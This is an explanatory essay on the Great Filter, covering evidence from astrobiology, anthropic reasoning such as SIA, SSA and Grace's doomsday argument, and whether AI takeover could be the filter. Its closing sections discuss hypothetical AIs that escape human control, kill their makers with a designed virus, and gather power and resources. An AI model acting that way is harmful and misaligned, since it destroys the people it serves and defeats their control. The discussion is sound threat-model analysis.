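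Learning that a product of several factors is small should mostly lower your estimate of the factor you were least sure about, which here is the origin of life. Depending on the evidence used, the median estimate of the fraction of planets with life fell by a factor of 7 to 10³⁷, while the median lifetime of civilisations fell by at most a factor of about two. Sandberg and colleagues therefore regard the empty sky as only very weak evidence that we will soon go extinct. In a popular summary of the paper, Sandberg adds that a filter in the past doesn't make us safe.

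The conclusion depends on being much less certain about the past than about the future. It would change if biologists narrowed the uncertainty about the early steps to less than about seven orders of magnitude, or if the chance of a civilisation becoming detectable were as uncertain as the origin of life. Sandberg and colleagues never let that chance fall below one in a hundred. Someone who thinks some technology might destroy all but one in 10²⁰ civilisations has a much wider range for *q*, which makes the empty sky worse news about the future.

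Evidence that microbes arise easily would not by itself overturn the result. The paper's factor for life covers only life capable of evolving into something complex, so the uncertainty could move from the origin of the first cell to a later step, such as the evolution of the modern genetic code.

### Would finding life be bad news?

Bostrom hopes that Mars is sterile, and he ranks the possible disappointments. Bacteria would be bad news, something like a trilobite very bad, and the fossil of a vertebrate the worst news ever printed. Verendel and Häggström (2015), in *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity*, tested this reasoning by splitting *p* into two parts. They call the chance that a planet develops primitive life *r*, and the chance that primitive life leads to a human-stage civilisation *s*, so that *p* = *r* × *s*. They then asked how a discovery would change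 the expected value of *q* under three priors:

- **Independent and uniform:** *r*, *s* and *q* could each be anything from 0 to 1, with equal probability.
- **Independent and log-uniform:** each could be anything from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 1, with the same probability for every factor of ten.
- **Identical and log-uniform:** the range is the same, but all three always have the same value, as if universes were either friendly to complexity at every stage or hostile to it at every stage.

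With 10²² planets, these priors give roughly the following expected values of *q*:

| Prior | Empty sky alone | And primitive life elsewhere | And a human-stage civilisation elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, uniform | 4% | 2% | 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Independent, log-uniform | 0.42% | 0.35% | 7 × 10⁻²² |
| Identical, log-uniform | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |

The first two priors support Bostrom on the direction of the effect, but its size varies. Under the uniform prior, finding primitive life elsewhere halves the expected value of *q*. Verendel and Häggström consider that prior unreasonable because it gives almost no probability to life being extremely rare. Under the log-uniform prior, the expected value falls by less than a fifth, because *s* still ranges over a hundred orders of magnitude and could still account for the filter. If the range stopped at 10⁻³⁰, the fall would be about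 half. Finding another civilisation at our stage would be far worse news under either prior, because the filter would then have to be ahead of us. A more complex fossil brings us closer to that case, so Bostrom's ranking holds.

The third prior reverses the result. It gives all three stages the same chance of success, so finding life suggests that the later stages are easier than we thought, and *q* rises a hundredfold. Even so, *q* stays below one in ten million, because the three chances must still multiply to no more than about 10⁻²². Verendel and Häggström find this prior too extreme, though they prove that a discovery can also raise *q* under a less rigid version. They treat all their conclusions as highly tentative. They also leave out the fact that we evolved, because whether it counts as evidence about *p* depends on the choice between SSA and SIA.

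### The evidence so far

In September 2025, Joel Hurowitz and colleagues reported in *Nature* that NASA's Perseverance rover had found possible traces of ancient microbes in a Martian mudstone. The rock contains organic carbon and small spots rich in iron phosphate and iron sulphide. Microbes on Earth produce such minerals, but they can also form without life. The rover has stored a sample, which is still on Mars.

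Even if we found real Martian fossils, we might learn little about how easily life starts. Rocks knocked loose by impacts have travelled between Earth and Mars, and Hanson points out that if life spread from one to the other, we would know hardly more than before. If you think there is a one in ten chance that the spots come from life with a separate origin, then under the independent log-uniform prior your expected value of *q* should fall by about a fiftieth, from 0.42% to a little over 0.41%.

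Life on a planet of another star would give clearer evidence, because it would almost certainly have its own origin. Kipping estimates that objects from other star systems could have seeded the Earth in time only if nearly all of them carried life. In April 2025, Nikku Madhusudhan and colleagues reported signs of dimethyl sulphide, a gas that on Earth comes mainly from marine microbes, on the planet K2-18b, 124 light-years away. Other astronomers reanalysed the observations and found no strong evidence of the gas, so the claim should barely change estimates of where the filter lies.

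A larger sample of planetary atmospheres could greatly change estimates of how much of the filter is behind us. Mills and colleagues predict that if life itself is a hard step, signs of it will be rare on Earth-like planets. If only oxygen-producing photosynthesis is hard, many planets should have atmospheres like that of the early Earth, and few should have much oxygen. If there are no hard steps, oxygen should be common on the older planets. By Hanson's reasoning, this last result would be the most worrying, because it would rule out several early steps as parts of the filter and so leave more of it ahead of us.

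Searches for large-scale engineering have so far suggested that more of the filter is behind us. Sandberg and colleagues calculated the effect of an earlier survey of roughly 100,000 galaxies, assuming even odds that such engineering is possible and a one per cent chance that a given civilisation achieves it. The survey raised the estimated chance that we are alone in the Milky Way from 52% to 66%, but lowered the estimated median lifetime of civilisations by only about a tenth. The more sensitive infrared searches of 2026 are further modest evidence that expanding civilisations are rare, and on this model they again mainly lower the estimate of how often life begins.

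A positive result could be good or bad news, depending on what astronomers found. A radio signal from a civilisation at our own stage would put us in the last column of the table above. A galaxy full of Dyson spheres would show that at least one civilisation had passed the whole filter, which would loosen the bound on *q*.

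## Why counting observers points to a filter ahead

Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), which favours worlds with more observers who could be you, our existence is strong evidence that civilisations like ours are common. If they are common and the sky is still empty, something must stop them after they reach our stage. Without the evidence from our existence, the empty sky looks fairly harmless. Biology leaves *p*, the chance that a planet reaches the human stage, uncertain by dozens of orders of magnitude, and a very low *p* would explain why we see no one.

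Figures from Sandberg, Drexler and Ord show how large this effect can be. Before counting the empty sky as evidence, they found a 52% chance that we are alone in the Milky Way but an average of 27 million civilisations per galaxy, because a minority of their scenarios are extremely crowded. If you weight each scenario by its number of civilisations, the chance that we are alone drops below one in 50 million. *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* argues more generally that the empty sky can't be strong evidence for a late filter as long as a large early one is quite plausible, but that SIA gives overwhelming reason to reject very large early filters.

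Katja Grace, then a student at the Australian National University, first published the argument in March 2010 in a blog post, *SIA doomsday* (2010).

### Three planets and three stages

Grace imagines a world with three planets. Each can pass through three stages: simple life, a technological civilisation confined to its own planet, and an expanding civilisation. The filter comes before one of these stages, and only one planet gets past it. Wherever the filter is, that planet reaches the last stage, because we see no other civilisations but have no reason to think expansion impossible. The table counts the planets that reach each stage.

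| Stage | Filter before life | Filter before intelligence | Filter before expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple life | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Civilisation like ours | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Expanding civilisation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 5 | 7 |

Suppose that the three worlds start out equally likely and that each entry stands for the same number of observers. Under SIA, you first multiply each world's probability by its total population, which gives weights of 3:5:7. Then you take into account that you are at the middle stage. That was true of one observer in three in the first world, one in five in the second and three in seven in the third. Multiplying again gives

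3 × 1/3 : 5 × 1/5 : 7 × 3/7 = 1 : 1 : 3.

The chance that the filter lies ahead has risen from a third to three fifths. With a billion planets instead of three, the weights would be 1:1:1,000,000,000.

Hanson had rejected the ordinary doomsday argument because he accepted SIA, which cancels it. Grace's argument relies on SIA, so he could not reject it for the same reason. In *Very Bad News* (Hanson 2010), he repeated Grace's argument and said that he had drastically raised his estimate of existential risk.

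### A range of possibilities

Suppose there are 10¹⁰ suitable planets and *p* × *q* is exactly 10⁻¹⁰, so we should expect one expanding civilisation. You have no idea how the filter divides between past and future, so you assign a 10% probability to each of the ten factor-of-ten ranges of *p* between 10⁻¹⁰ and 1.

SIA multiplies the weight of each value of *p* by *p*, because the number of human-stage civilisations is proportional to *p*. The prior density was proportional to 1/*p*, so the two factors cancel and every value between 10⁻¹⁰ and 1 becomes equally likely. The probability that *p* is above 0.1 is therefore about 90%.

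| Chance of reaching our stage (*p*) | Prior | Under SIA | Chance of expanding (*q*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 1 | 10% | 90% | 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁹ |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 10% | 9% | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.001 to 0.01 | 10% | 0.9% | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| below 0.001 | 70% | 0.1% | above 10⁻⁷ |

Before you count observers, the average value of *q* is about 4%. Afterwards, it is about one in 430 million.

With *p* × *q* fixed, if a late filter lets through one civilisation in *k*, SIA multiplies the odds of that filter over no late filter by *k*. Grace has remarked that even a one-in-a-billion prior for a large future filter can be overturned. For example, suppose you are almost certain that the whole filter is behind us, and give only one chance in a billion to a late filter that lets through one civilisation in 10¹⁰. SIA multiplies those odds by 10¹⁰, so they become ten to one, or 91%, in favour of the late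 filter.

You can resist the conclusion if your prior for late filters falls faster than their size grows. If you are certain that at least one human-stage civilisation in a hundred goes on to expand, counting observers can never boost late filters by more than a factor of a hundred, however many planets there are. Hanson seems to want a prior like this. In *Beware Future Filters*, he accepts that counting observers boosts future filters, and that bigger filters get a bigger boost. But he finds each of the possible future catastrophes he considers unlikely, and still thinks that almost all of the filter is probably behind us, perhaps at the origin of life. If he relies on SIA, he can think this only by giving extremely low priors to large late filters. It isn't obvious that anyone knows enough about future technology to justify a prior of one in 10²⁰.

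### Why SIA doesn't cancel this argument too

Grace's thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter* (2010), explains why SIA cancels one doomsday argument but produces another. The Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) weights a possible world by *a*/(*a* + *b*), where *a* is the number of people in your situation and *b* is the number who aren't. Adding SIA changes the weight to *a*.

In the ordinary doomsday argument, the possible worlds differ only in *b*, the number of people born after you. Since *a* is the same in all of them, SIA cancels the shift from SSA and returns you to your prior probabilities. In the filter argument *a* varies, because a world with an easy past has more civilisations at our stage. SSA may already favour such a world, and SIA then adds to that shift.

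This also explains how SIA can bear on the future. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* stresses that SIA never makes you more confident of a future event just because it would create more people. If you know that a machine has a one in 50 chance of destroying the world tomorrow, SIA leaves that chance at one in 50. In the filter argument, where the odds aren't known at the start, SIA changes your estimate of how many planets have reached our stage, and the empty sky then limits how many of them can have gone further.

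Stuart Armstrong, in *SIA won't doom you* (2010), objected that SIA gives us no information about the future once we account for the present date. Grace replied that information about the past and present is enough. If something has been stopping civilisations at our stage until now, it probably still is.

Grace's word "doomsday" is a little too strong. The argument gives reason to think *q* is low, and *q* would also be low if civilisations survived but never expanded.

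### Do the other rules agree?

The argument's assumptions are easier to see in an example without cosmology. Suppose an ocean has forty large islands. Twenty are easy to reach, and over the centuries a hundred groups of settlers land on each. Only ten groups land on each of the other twenty. Half of the islands of each kind are safe, but on the rest a disaster kills each group before the next arrives. Your group has just landed on one of the islands and found nobody there.

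On a safe island only the first group finds it empty, so the twenty safe islands account for twenty such landings. The ten dangerous islands that are easy to reach account for 1,000, and the ten that are hard to reach account for 100. About 98% of groups in your position are therefore on dangerous islands, so you should expect a disaster. The easy crossing corresponds to a high *p* and the disaster to a low *q*.

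SSA and SIA can both give this answer, because all forty islands exist and you are only unsure which one you are on. In the case of the universe, you are also unsure which of several possible worlds is real. SSA and SIA differ over whether a possible world should get more weight because it has more places where you could have been.

Full Non-indexical Conditioning (FNC) gives the same result as SIA here, because a world with three times as many civilisations at our stage is about three times as likely to contain someone with exactly your memories.

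SSA is less predictable because it depends on the reference class. In Grace's three-planet model the results are as follows.

| Rule and reference class | Filter before life | Filter before intelligence | Filter before expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSA, our stage only | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| SSA, our stage and earlier | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| SSA, our stage and later | 29% | 29% | 43% |
| SSA, all stages | 35% | 21% | 45% |
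| SIA, any of these classes | 20% | 20% | 60% |

If your reference class includes simpler creatures, a filter between them and us becomes less likely, because it would leave many of them for each of us. If the class includes members of expanding civilisations, a filter between us and them becomes more likely, because it would leave fewer of them relative to us. This second case is much like the ordinary doomsday argument. If the class includes only people at our stage, you learn nothing about the filter's location from counting observers.

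These shifts are small because every civilisation in the model has the same population. An expanding civilisation could be far larger than ours. If each one has a thousand times as many observers as ours, and your reference class includes them, the chance of a late filter under SSA is almost exactly 60%, the same as under SIA. This is because all three worlds have the same number of expanding civilisations, so the share of observers who are at our stage depends almost entirely on how many civilisations reach it.

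Grace concludes that we should raise our estimate of extinction risk if we are confident that one of the three rules is right. But the thesis acknowledges that SSA doesn't always support this. People can accept SSA and still see no reason to expect a late filter if they think that beings in an expanding civilisation would be too unlike us to belong in our reference class.

A rule proposed in 2026 seems at first to remove the effect. Brewer and colleagues object to what FNC implies about Alice, a prisoner who has spent her life in a cell and knows nothing of astronomy. Suppose she gives equal probability to each power of ten for the chance that life arises on a suitable planet. FNC then makes her 99.9% sure, just from the fact that she exists, that the chance is above one in a thousand. This is the same calculation as in the example with 10¹⁰ planets.

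Their alternative, Full Indexical Conditioning (FIC), multiplies the chance that someone with Alice's memories exists by the chance that a random draw from all observers would pick that person. If there are *M* observers, and each has a tiny chance ε of matching Alice, the first chance is about ε*M* and the second is 1/*M*. The product is about ε however many observers there are, so Alice learns only that the universe has at least one observer. In the example with 10¹⁰ planets, the chance that *p* exceeds one tenth would barely change from 10%.

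But that calculation counts all observers together, whether or not their civilisation has expanded. Brewer and colleagues also consider what Alice could learn from having been born in Wales. In that example, FIC favours each hypothesis in proportion to the share of people who would be Welsh if it were true. If we treat our stage of development like a country of birth, FIC favours worlds in which a large share of observers live in civilisations that haven't expanded. A late filter would produce such a world, so FIC removes the effect only if we leave later observers out of the count. The ordinary doomsday argument also still applies under FIC.

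### We know which planet we are on

Brian Tomasik once thought he had found a mistake in Grace's argument. His post *Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?* starts from how much we know about our own planet, including its mass, its distance from the Sun and the history of its life. Nobody on another planet in the observable universe could have the same experiences unless they were badly deceived. Only one civilisation is ours, however many alien ones exist, so Tomasik questioned why their number should affect how likely we are to be here.

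He later withdrew the objection. He had been comparing "the filter is early and you exist on Earth" with "the filter is late and you exist on Earth", but both already assume that you exist, which is the fact that needs explaining. Suppose there are four planets, including Earth, and you will exist if life arises on Earth. If an early filter lets life arise on only one planet, the chance that you exist is 1/4. If the filter is late and life arises on all four, the chance is 1. Your existence therefore favours the late filter by four to one, even though there is only one of you in either case.

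A commenter gave a version with two planets. In it, you start out thinking there is a 25% chance of life on Earth alone, a 25% chance of life only at Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, and a 50% chance of life at both. Finding life on Earth rules out the second possibility, which raises the chance that both have life to 67%.

Defenders of SSA can still object that this treats "life arose on Earth" as something we might have found to be false. If life had arisen only at Alpha Centauri, the observers there would have called their own planet home and reasoned the same way. On this view, the evidence is only that some planet has observers, which both hypotheses predict. Olum's ten rooms example raises the same question of whether existing is more like winning a random draw or having a guaranteed place.

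### Bigger worlds and late starters

Armstrong at first accepted Grace's argument, then decided that it depends on the choice of prior. He imagines four equally likely worlds, two with early filters and two with late ones. In each pair, one world has one human-stage civilisation and the other has two. SIA doubles the weight of each world with two civilisations, so the chance of a late filter stays at 50%. With some other priors, SIA makes an early filter more likely.

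Grace answered that the example works only because the worlds with early filters start with more planets. For a world of any given size, a late filter leaves more people like us. This seems right, because we know of no connection between the number of planets in the universe and how easily life starts on them. A reasonable prior therefore treats the two as independent, which restores the shift towards late filters.

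Timing is a harder problem. A civilisation that appeared two thousand years after its galaxy formed would have no reason to infer a filter from an empty sky, because it would probably be the first, while one that appeared after a trillion years would have overwhelming reason to infer one. Armstrong describes a universe in which life everywhere takes several billion years to develop and nothing ever stops it. Its galaxies are now full of civilisations at about our level, none of which has had time to expand. This universe has no filter ahead, and although it is very unlikely, SIA would greatly raise its probability.

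For this to work, the number of civilisations must have risen from almost none to a great many within a very short time. A head start of a few million years, less than a thousandth of the Earth's age, would be enough for one civilisation to cross much of the galaxy. Civilisations on planets that differ in age by billions of years would not normally arise so close together. Armstrong expected that working through the reasonable priors would show that SIA still raises the chance of doom, but only slightly. The example with 10¹⁰ planets suggests that the effect could be much larger if civilisations arise at widely different times.

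The June 2026 physics paper *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* starts from the same tension between the crowded universe that SIA leads us to expect and the silent one we seem to observe. It suggests that anyone who accepts SIA must suppose that something limits the number of observers, and counts this as indirect support for its own candidate, a destructive "infection" of the universe. So SIA may point to a shared external cause of destruction rather than a mistake that nearly every civilisation makes for itself.

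### The presumptuous philosopher

The best-known objection to SIA is a thought experiment by Bostrom. Physicists have two equally plausible theories, one in which the universe contains a trillion trillion observers and one in which it contains a trillion times as many. They are about to run a simple experiment to decide between them when a philosopher tells them not to bother, because the second theory is already a trillion times more likely. Neal points out that a result against the second theory would hardly matter to such a philosopher, because the chance that someone had cheated or made a mistake would still be much greater than one in a trillion.

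Neal thinks the story combines two cases. The theories might differ in the size of the universe, or only in how densely observers fill it. He finds no clear answer in the first case, but defends the philosopher's reasoning in the second. Grace's argument depends only on the second case, because all of its worlds have the same number of planets.

*Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* defends the philosopher in both cases. In its thought experiment, there are a vast number of eggs, each of which would hatch into a particular person, and either all of them hatch or only a few million do. If you find that you have hatched, you have very strong evidence that they all do, because otherwise your own egg almost certainly wouldn't have hatched. The comparison with planets is fairly close, since the Earth existed for some time before anything lived on it and might have stayed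 lifeless. But a defender of SSA will say that you could never have found your egg unhatched.

Defenders of SIA also point to the strange results of rejecting it. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* takes another story from Bostrom, in which Adam and Eve are the only people so far and know that if they have a child, the human race will number two billion. To spare Adam a hunt, they firmly resolve to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave. Suppose the chance of such a deer is one in a million. Under SSA, being one of the first two people is a billion times more likely if there is no child, so Adam should be 99.9% sure that the deer will come.

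SSA can also lead to presumptuous conclusions about the past. If archaeologists found strong evidence of quadrillions of prehistoric people just like us, a philosopher who accepts SSA would have to tell them that their data were probably wrong, since otherwise we would be unlikely to find ourselves living so late.

Bostrom accepts the conclusion about Adam. He thinks any sound method of reasoning will mislead some people in very unusual positions, such as Adam's. Brewer and colleagues defend FIC in a similar way. They note that someone born in Monaco who knew nothing else about the world's population might reasonably think there is a 75% chance that Monaco has more people than the United States. Ordinary statistics also misleads people who draw an unusual sample. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* replies that Adam's confidence in the deer is unreasonable whether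 or not the deer comes, so his problem isn't bad luck.

That seems a real problem for SSA, but SIA has one too, because it makes us nearly certain how many planets are inhabited before we look at any. SIA also favours theories in which every possible person exists. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* accepts this and replies that some philosophers hold such theories for other reasons. It also recommends not being certain of SIA, so that evidence still counts.

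Doubt about SIA weakens Grace's argument but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose you give SIA a 20% chance of being right and otherwise accept a rule on which our existence is no evidence about *p*. In the example with 10¹⁰ planets, the weighted average of the two answers is a 26% chance that *p* exceeds one tenth, compared with 10% before you counted observers. If you gave SIA a 50% chance of being right, the average would be 50%.

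### How far the reasoning reaches

Turchin (2020), in *Presumptuous Philosopher Proves Panspermia*, applies the philosopher's reasoning to interstellar panspermia, the idea that rocks or comets carry life from one star system to another. Imagine two galaxies in which life has started just once each, but can travel between stars in only one of them. In that galaxy, life might spread to ten billion planets within a few billion years, while in the other it stays on one. Observers should then expect, by ten billion to one, to find themselves in the galaxy where life can travel.

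The odds also depend on how common universes that allow panspermia are. If only one in a million does, the odds in favour of panspermia are still ten thousand to one, but if only one in a trillion does, they are a hundred to one against. Turchin assumes that many regions with different physical laws actually exist, which lets him use SSA instead of SIA, as with the islands.

He concludes that a very rare origin of life can't explain the empty sky, because a single origin would be enough to fill a galaxy. Either the filter is ahead of us or many civilisations are hiding nearby, and he regards both as dangerous.

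This is the presumptuous philosopher problem applied to a real scientific question. Turchin cites an estimate by Lingam and Loeb that about 400 interstellar objects roughly 100 metres in radius could have struck the Earth before life began here, but grants that the long chain of events needed to deliver life seems highly improbable. That would normally count heavily against panspermia, but to cancel a factor of ten billion, the evidence would have to be ten billion times more likely if panspermia were false than if it were true, and few findings in astronomy are that decisive. Other hypotheses that imply many more observers would get a similar boost. One is that we live in a computer simulation, which *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* uses against Grace's conclusion. Another, which Turchin lists among the objections to his own argument, is that life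 starts easily. Easy origins and panspermia would both fill the galaxy with planets that have life, so which of them is true hardly affects where the filter lies.

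## Whether a takeover by AI can be the filter

An AI takeover could end a civilisation without being the Great Filter, which is whatever prevents the settlement of other stars, whether by living things or by machines. A machine that destroys its makers may go on to settle other stars, in which case the takeover would not help explain why we see no sign of other civilisations. AI still looks like an obvious candidate if something stops nearly every civilisation at about our stage, because any species that builds computers might go on to build machines more capable than itself and then lose control of them.

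### An expanding AI has passed the filter

Grace made this point in 2010 in a blog post, *SIA says AI is no big threat*. She considers an AI that escapes human control in the next century or so and then reshapes everything it can reach to suit its goals. Her reasoning runs as follows:

1. Such an AI would be an expanding civilisation that began as dead matter around our star, so our star would have passed the entire Great Filter.
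2. If anyone close enough to affect us by now had produced one earlier, our part of the universe would already look different.
3. It doesn't seem to, so we would be the first in that region to get this far.
4. Therefore, if an AI of this kind is in our future, the whole filter is behind us.

Hanson's bound gives the same result. The chance *q* that a human-stage civilisation goes on to expand includes the chance *a* that it produces a machine that kills its makers and then expands. Since *a* can't be greater than *q*, *N* × *p* × *a* can't be much more than 1 either. With 10²² planets, one in a hundred of which reaches our stage, *a* is at most about 10⁻²⁰. If *p* is instead 10⁻²², the empty sky puts no limit on *a*, which could be anything from 0 to 1.

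*UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, starts from Hanson's passing remark that the disaster ahead can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because we should be able to see one. (UFAI stands for "unfriendly AI", a machine whose goals conflict with human flourishing.) The post argues that the more confident you are that the filter is ahead, the less you should expect an expanding AI, because the many civilisations at our stage would have produced many of them. Confidence that such an AI will destroy us is therefore a reason to place more of the filter in the past. The economist James Miller, whose own argument depends on distinguishing a future filter from destruction by AI, also treats the two dangers as mutually exclusive.

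None of this shows that AI is safe. The post describes a universe in which a planet has one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of producing intelligent life, and only one civilisation in ten gets through the development of AI. The sky there would be empty, and AI would still be extremely dangerous. In a comment on the post, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, said that he and his colleagues had always thought unfriendly AI made the puzzle worse. He suspected, and hoped, that some hidden factor makes civilisations rare.

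Grace's *Light cone eating AI explosions are not filters* extends the point to other catastrophes. Some would be too big to be filters, such as a collapse of space that destroyed everyone in the observable universe at once. If that had already happened to somebody else, we wouldn't be here. Others would destroy humanity, or much of what we value, without preventing the settlement of space. AI belongs in this second group, since a superintelligent machine would presumably be better at settling space than people are.

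The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) makes an expanding AI less likely still, because a world in which we are about to produce one has very few civilisations at our stage. In the earlier example with 10¹⁰ planets, if AIs that have displaced their makers carry out half of all expansions, SIA lowers the average chance that a civilisation like ours produces such an AI from about 2% to about one in 860 million. Grace concludes that SIA lowers the chance of both horrible and peaceful space colonisation.

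Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), the answer depends on whether AIs belong to your reference class. If they do, an AI explosion would probably create so many later observers that you would be very unlikely to live before it, so you should not expect one. If they don't, the doomsday argument favours a takeover, because your early position would be surprising if vast numbers of people came later, and a takeover would prevent that.

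### The filter is early, or AI is hard

*The Great Filter is early, or AI is hard*, a 2014 LessWrong post, uses the argument to conclude that either the filter is behind us or AI is hard to build. Once somebody develops AI, the AI could easily colonise the universe, so the filter must come before that. If AI is easy to build, a civilisation at our stage is close to building it, which leaves almost no time for a filter between our stage and AI.

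Each advance in AI makes the second answer less plausible, at least for systems that could run an expansion. A reader who accepts the premises should therefore have become more confident since 2014 that the filter is behind us. This conflicts with SIA, which favours worlds where many civilisations have reached our stage. A reader who accepts both must suppose that something else stops those civilisations in whatever time is left.

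Readers of the post suggested that perhaps AI is about fifty years away and nearly every species destroys itself just before developing it. But civilisations would probably not discover technologies in the same order. To destroy nearly all of them, the fatal invention would have to be a direct prerequisite of advanced AI, or something that always arrives with it.

Another reply is that most AIs would stay at home. People trying to build a safe machine might give early versions goals that concern only their own planet, and the builders of an AI weapon would have no reason to give it goals involving other stars. A defender of the post answered that energy is useful for almost any goal and plentiful elsewhere. But a machine with a local task might finish long before any energy from another star could arrive. The reply seems fair for many machines, but a filter would require nearly all of them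 to stay at home, which is much less convincing.

The weakest premise may be that an AI could easily cross interstellar space. One reader pointed out that if there is a Great Filter, something surprising must happen, so even unlikely-sounding possibilities deserve attention, including a mistake in our astrophysics. Someone who is 99% sure that an AI could make the crossing should not dismiss the other 1% if every alternative explanation also looks improbable.

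### Two proposals that AI is the filter

In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, the astronomer Garrett (2024) argues that civilisations develop AI much faster than they learn to live on several planets. Until they do, a single disaster can wipe them out. Garrett therefore estimates that a typical civilisation communicates for about 100 to 200 years.

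Garrett uses the Drake equation to estimate how many civilisations we should expect to hear. The astronomical factors multiply to about 0.1 a year, and an optimistic value for the product of the biological and technological factors is also 0.1. These values imply that one new radio-using civilisation arises in the galaxy every hundred years. If each lasts 100 to 200 years, only one or two exist at any time, so we should not be surprised that radio searches have found nothing.

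This explains radio silence well, but the absence of settlers is harder to explain. If one civilisation arose per century, about 100 million would have arisen over ten billion years. If one in a million of those had left behind a machine that spread, there would have been a hundred expansions, and nearly all would have had ample time to cross the galaxy.

The proposal therefore depends on what happens to the AI after its makers are gone. Garrett describes two kinds of disaster. In one, rival groups hand military decisions to AI, and a conflict escalates into a nuclear war that destroys both the people and their machines. In the other, a superintelligent AI decides that its makers are a nuisance and releases a lethal virus. The virus wouldn't harm the AI, and Garrett doesn't explain what would stop it afterwards. He notes that a civilisation of machines would be especially well suited to space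 travel and could spread throughout the galaxy. He takes the lack of any sign of this as further evidence that something halts civilisations within a few centuries. But that inference assumes that the machines die too, which still needs an explanation.

In *Could AI be the Great Filter?*, Bailey (2023) arrives at AI by eliminating other candidates. Natural disasters are too rare, climate change is slow enough to allow a response, and nuclear weapons are relatively hard to make and have so far been kept under control. Advanced AI would be like a second intelligent species on the same planet, much as we were to the Neanderthals, who died out. Like a paperclip maximiser, such a machine would probably try to protect itself and gather resources and power.

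In Bailey's scenario, the AI outlasts its makers and may seek resources on other worlds, possibly including Earth. Bailey suggests that the filter could be such a machine moving through space and wiping out any biological rivals that reveal themselves. But that machine would itself be an expanding civilisation. It could be a filter for everyone else, but something must then explain why it has left our solar system, and apparently every other, in a natural state. A machine that gathers resources wherever it can would be unlikely to leave them that way.

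Bailey also thinks that finding an alien AI with no trace of the species that built it would support the idea that AI is the filter. On Hanson's definition, finding an AI that had spread between the stars would count against that idea, because it would show that something had got past the filter. Finding the remains of an AI that had stopped working on its home planet would be much better evidence for Bailey's view.

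### Disasters that leave nothing to expand

An AI disaster can be part of the filter if nothing capable of spreading survives it. In the simplest case, a machine kills its makers, perhaps with a virus it designed, before it can run power stations, mines and chip factories without them. It then fails when its equipment wears out. An AI with a purely local goal might also achieve it and switch itself off. A reader of *The Great Filter is early, or AI is hard* suggested a machine that destroys all life on its planet to end suffering. Others replied that it would probably realise that life could arise elsewhere and expand to prevent that too.

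AI might also remain a tool and help people start a nuclear war or make a plague. The filter would then be war or disease, and AI would make it more reliable. This avoids the problem that the AI would outlive its makers, but the disaster would have to strike almost every civilisation before it built machines that could maintain themselves. The disaster would also have to be far more thorough than past human wars and epidemics.

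Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, proposes a much gentler ending through low fertility. The world's fertility rate has fallen from 5.3 births per woman in 1963 to about 2.2 in 2023, close to the level needed to replace the population. Dougan forecasts a fall to about 1.35, which would leave some 10 million people by around 2550 and 10,000 by around 3000. If prosperity and contraception lower fertility this far in every intelligent species, each would gradually die out.

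Machines could take over the work of a shrinking population, so Dougan asks why they haven't colonised the galaxy. Dougan suggests that machines never become conscious. They remain tools and stop when the last of their makers dies.

The inference has two gaps. Expansion doesn't require consciousness, since a paperclip maximiser needs only a goal and the ability to pursue it. The absence of alien machines is evidence about machines only if many civilisations have existed to build them. If *p* is tiny, there were none, and the absence is no evidence about what our own machines will do. In effect, Dougan takes the "AI is hard" side of the dilemma without ruling out an early filter. The population forecast also requires fertility to stay low in every group for centuries, although any group that kept having larger families would make up a growing share of the population.

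### Machines that spread without being seen

We might also see nothing because the machines do little that we could detect. The astrophysicist Sergey Popov has proposed that AI advisers would talk civilisations out of expanding if the main motives were prestige and romance. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, agrees that a rational AI might reject a galactic empire but doubts that it would refuse to make backups. A civilisation confined to one star can lose everything in a single catastrophe, and keeping copies of its knowledge and genomes elsewhere would protect them while using few resources.

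Ivliev imagines a ten-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light. Launching it would take about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of energy, roughly the sunlight that falls on a square-kilometre solar collector in nine hours at the Earth's distance from the Sun. There are about 10,000 star systems within 100 light-years, so one launch a year could send a probe to each in 10,000 years. If every successful probe then built two or three more from local materials, there would be between a million and a billion stations within a few million years. Probes at this speed could cross the whole galaxy in about ten million years.

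The stations would be hard to notice because they would hibernate for long periods, send few signals and use little material. Their makers would limit copying and keep the power to shut them down, since probes that copied themselves freely could endanger everyone. Out of caution or respect for life, they might observe inhabited planets from a distance and keep their equipment on airless moons and asteroids.

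Planets and stars would therefore remain almost untouched, and new life could still arise and evolve undisturbed on worlds like ours. A galaxy full of these stations could keep producing civilisations at our stage for billions of years, and each would see an empty sky.

Quiet expansion weakens the link between the empty sky and a small *q*, but Ivliev still thinks the lack of any known artefact here is evidence against a civilisation having existed nearby, since even one old civilisation could have sent probes almost everywhere. He places the filter before the stage at which a civilisation can run self-maintaining industry in space without much human help. Humanity might reach that stage in 50 to 200 years. This would be a late filter, and the difficulty of controlling AI could be part of it.

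How strongly the absence of artefacts counts as evidence depends on how thoroughly people have searched for them. Ivliev acknowledges that artefact searches remain underdeveloped and that a small, inactive probe could be very hard to find. At present, the absence of artefacts is weaker evidence than the absence of large-scale engineering on Earth or among the asteroids.

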